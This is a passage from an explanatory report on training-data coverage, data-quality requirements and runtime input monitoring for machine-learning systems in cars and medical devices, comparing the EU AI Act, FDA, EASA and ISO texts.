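Covering every combination quickly becomes impossible as the list of attributes grows. Ten attributes with three ranges each give 59,049 combinations, and 200 images of each would require 11.8 million labels. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Here that means only 405 pairs, and each image covers 45 of them. The data can still miss a dangerous combination of three or more values, such as a child at a junction on a snowy night.

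A minimum count also doesn't ensure variety within a condition, since 200 frames of one street would satisfy it. The minimum for a test set depends instead on the error rate that the developer wants to claim.

Hodge and colleagues list four qualities that a dataset needs:

- It is complete if it covers the intended operational design domain.
- It is relevant if it contains no data from outside that domain.
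- It is accurate if collecting and processing the data have not introduced a shift of their own.
- It is balanced if the mix of classes, and of examples within each class, suits the purpose.

The table mainly tests completeness. Balance may require different numbers in different rows, because the car might drive in rain far more often than in snow.

### Unlabelled and web-scale data

None of these texts bans training on unlabelled or web-scale data, but they differ in what a developer has to provide.

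| Text | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of unlabelled or pretraining data | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Law, not yet applicable | No mention | Origin of the data, labelling practices, representativeness, known gaps |
| FDA draft | Non-binding draft | Lists unsupervised and semi-supervised training among the methods to describe | The pretraining dataset and how the company obtained the model |
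| EASA proposal | Proposal | Covers supervised and unsupervised learning | Controls on collection, selection, labelling and representativeness |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary standards | No ban | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Whether a company can meet the FDA's request for a downloaded foundation model depends on what the supplier discloses about the training data. A company that uses DINOv3 can report that the images came mostly from public Instagram posts and explain how Meta selected them. If the supplier keeps the data secret, the company cannot name the dataset, although the draft allows other approaches that satisfy the law. Other training data should represent the device's patients, but the draft's sections on data and models do not specify whether pretraining data must do so too.

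Article 10 leaves more room for dispute. Read literally, "training data sets" include the pretraining data, but no hospital supplier could examine 1.7 billion images for errors and gaps. A narrower reading would limit the duty to the data the supplier uses for fine-tuning and testing. Other parts of the Act require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That duty may not extend to a model that only analyses images, and a summary would not show how many images contain snow.

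Web-scale data also conflict with the four qualities. A pool of Instagram posts is full of meals and holiday pictures, which are irrelevant to a car by Hodge's definition, yet the same variety helps the network handle unfamiliar streets. A sensible compromise, which none of the texts spells out, would be to require the four qualities of the fine-tuning and test data and treat the pretrained network like a component bought from a supplier, which the developer has to test.

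The FDA's questions about annotators' expertise and instructions do not make sense for pseudo-labels, which come from a teacher network. Pseudo-labels seem acceptable for training, because the FDA's list of training methods includes semi-supervised learning, which often uses them. But they would be hard to defend as the correct answers in a test, because the draft defines a reference standard as the best available truth about each case.

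### Why coverage needs monitoring

Even a complete checklist does not guarantee that the system will recognise everything on it. Hodge and colleagues explain this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars, which can fail for three different reasons:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. The car has to detect that it is somewhere it was not built for.
- A rare European sign belongs to the domain, but the training set has too few pictures of it. More data would help.
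- The training set contains enough pictures of another sign, but the network never learned it, perhaps because the developer chose settings that gave the best average score. This calls for a change in training.

A safety claim holds only inside the operational design domain, and a car can leave that domain without obvious signs. Conditions also change after testing. A camera mounting loosens, fog becomes thicker than anyone planned for, or an owner takes a car built for American roads to Britain. Hodge and colleagues therefore argue that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, must also show that the system will stay safe in use.

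That calls for a monitor that checks inputs as they arrive. Regulators usually use "monitoring" to mean tracking a product's results over months, which can reveal a problem only after it has affected people. Inputs that trigger an alarm also help developers choose which conditions to add to the next training set.

A monitor needs a measurable target of its own. Suppose a developer requires it to flag 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and no more than 1 percent of familiar ones, and 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise up to 999 false alarms. At that upper limit, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real, so a car that stopped at every alarm would stop far too often. Better training data coverage makes fewer scenes unfamiliar, and the monitor limits the harm from those that remain.

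The monitor can be part of the network, as in Williams's method for withholding predictions. This is efficient, but the monitor's performance then depends on the network's. A separate program checks the network more independently but needs more computing.

Poor labels can also weaken a monitor. Hodge and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained 20 detection methods with unreliable labels. Detection became clearly worse, and many of the methods could not tell a familiar image that the network had misclassified from an unfamiliar one. A developer who spends less on labels may therefore lose some of the protection meant to compensate for the resulting mistakes.

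### Documentation and performance

These rules are open to the objection that they reward paperwork. A company can sell a poor model after describing every annotator, and a better model may fail the review because nobody can say what data it was trained on. Small companies would find the paperwork hardest to afford, and EU lawmakers have admitted that the burden was heavier than expected.

A good test score can mislead when the training and test data share the same flaw. The FDA's draft mentions photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, that include a ruler. If rulers appear mainly beside cancers in both datasets, a model can score well by detecting rulers. The score alone would not reveal this, but a record of how each clinic took its photographs might. The same applies to the pathology models that recognise which hospital an image came from. For very rare errors, few developers can afford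 a test large enough to measure how often they occur, so developers have to rely partly on evidence about what the training data covers.

Regulators also look for test results as well as documents. The FDA wants results from separate sites and for subgroups, and EASA wants robustness tests. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before and after they go on sale. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the idea under discussion as a "competency-based approach", which suggests more weight on what a device can be shown to do.

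The objection is strongest for pretraining data, because even a full inventory of a web collection would not show what the model had learned from it. If a car uses a downloaded vision model, a regulator would learn more from tests on labelled data from snowy streets than from a description of the billion images the model was pretrained on.
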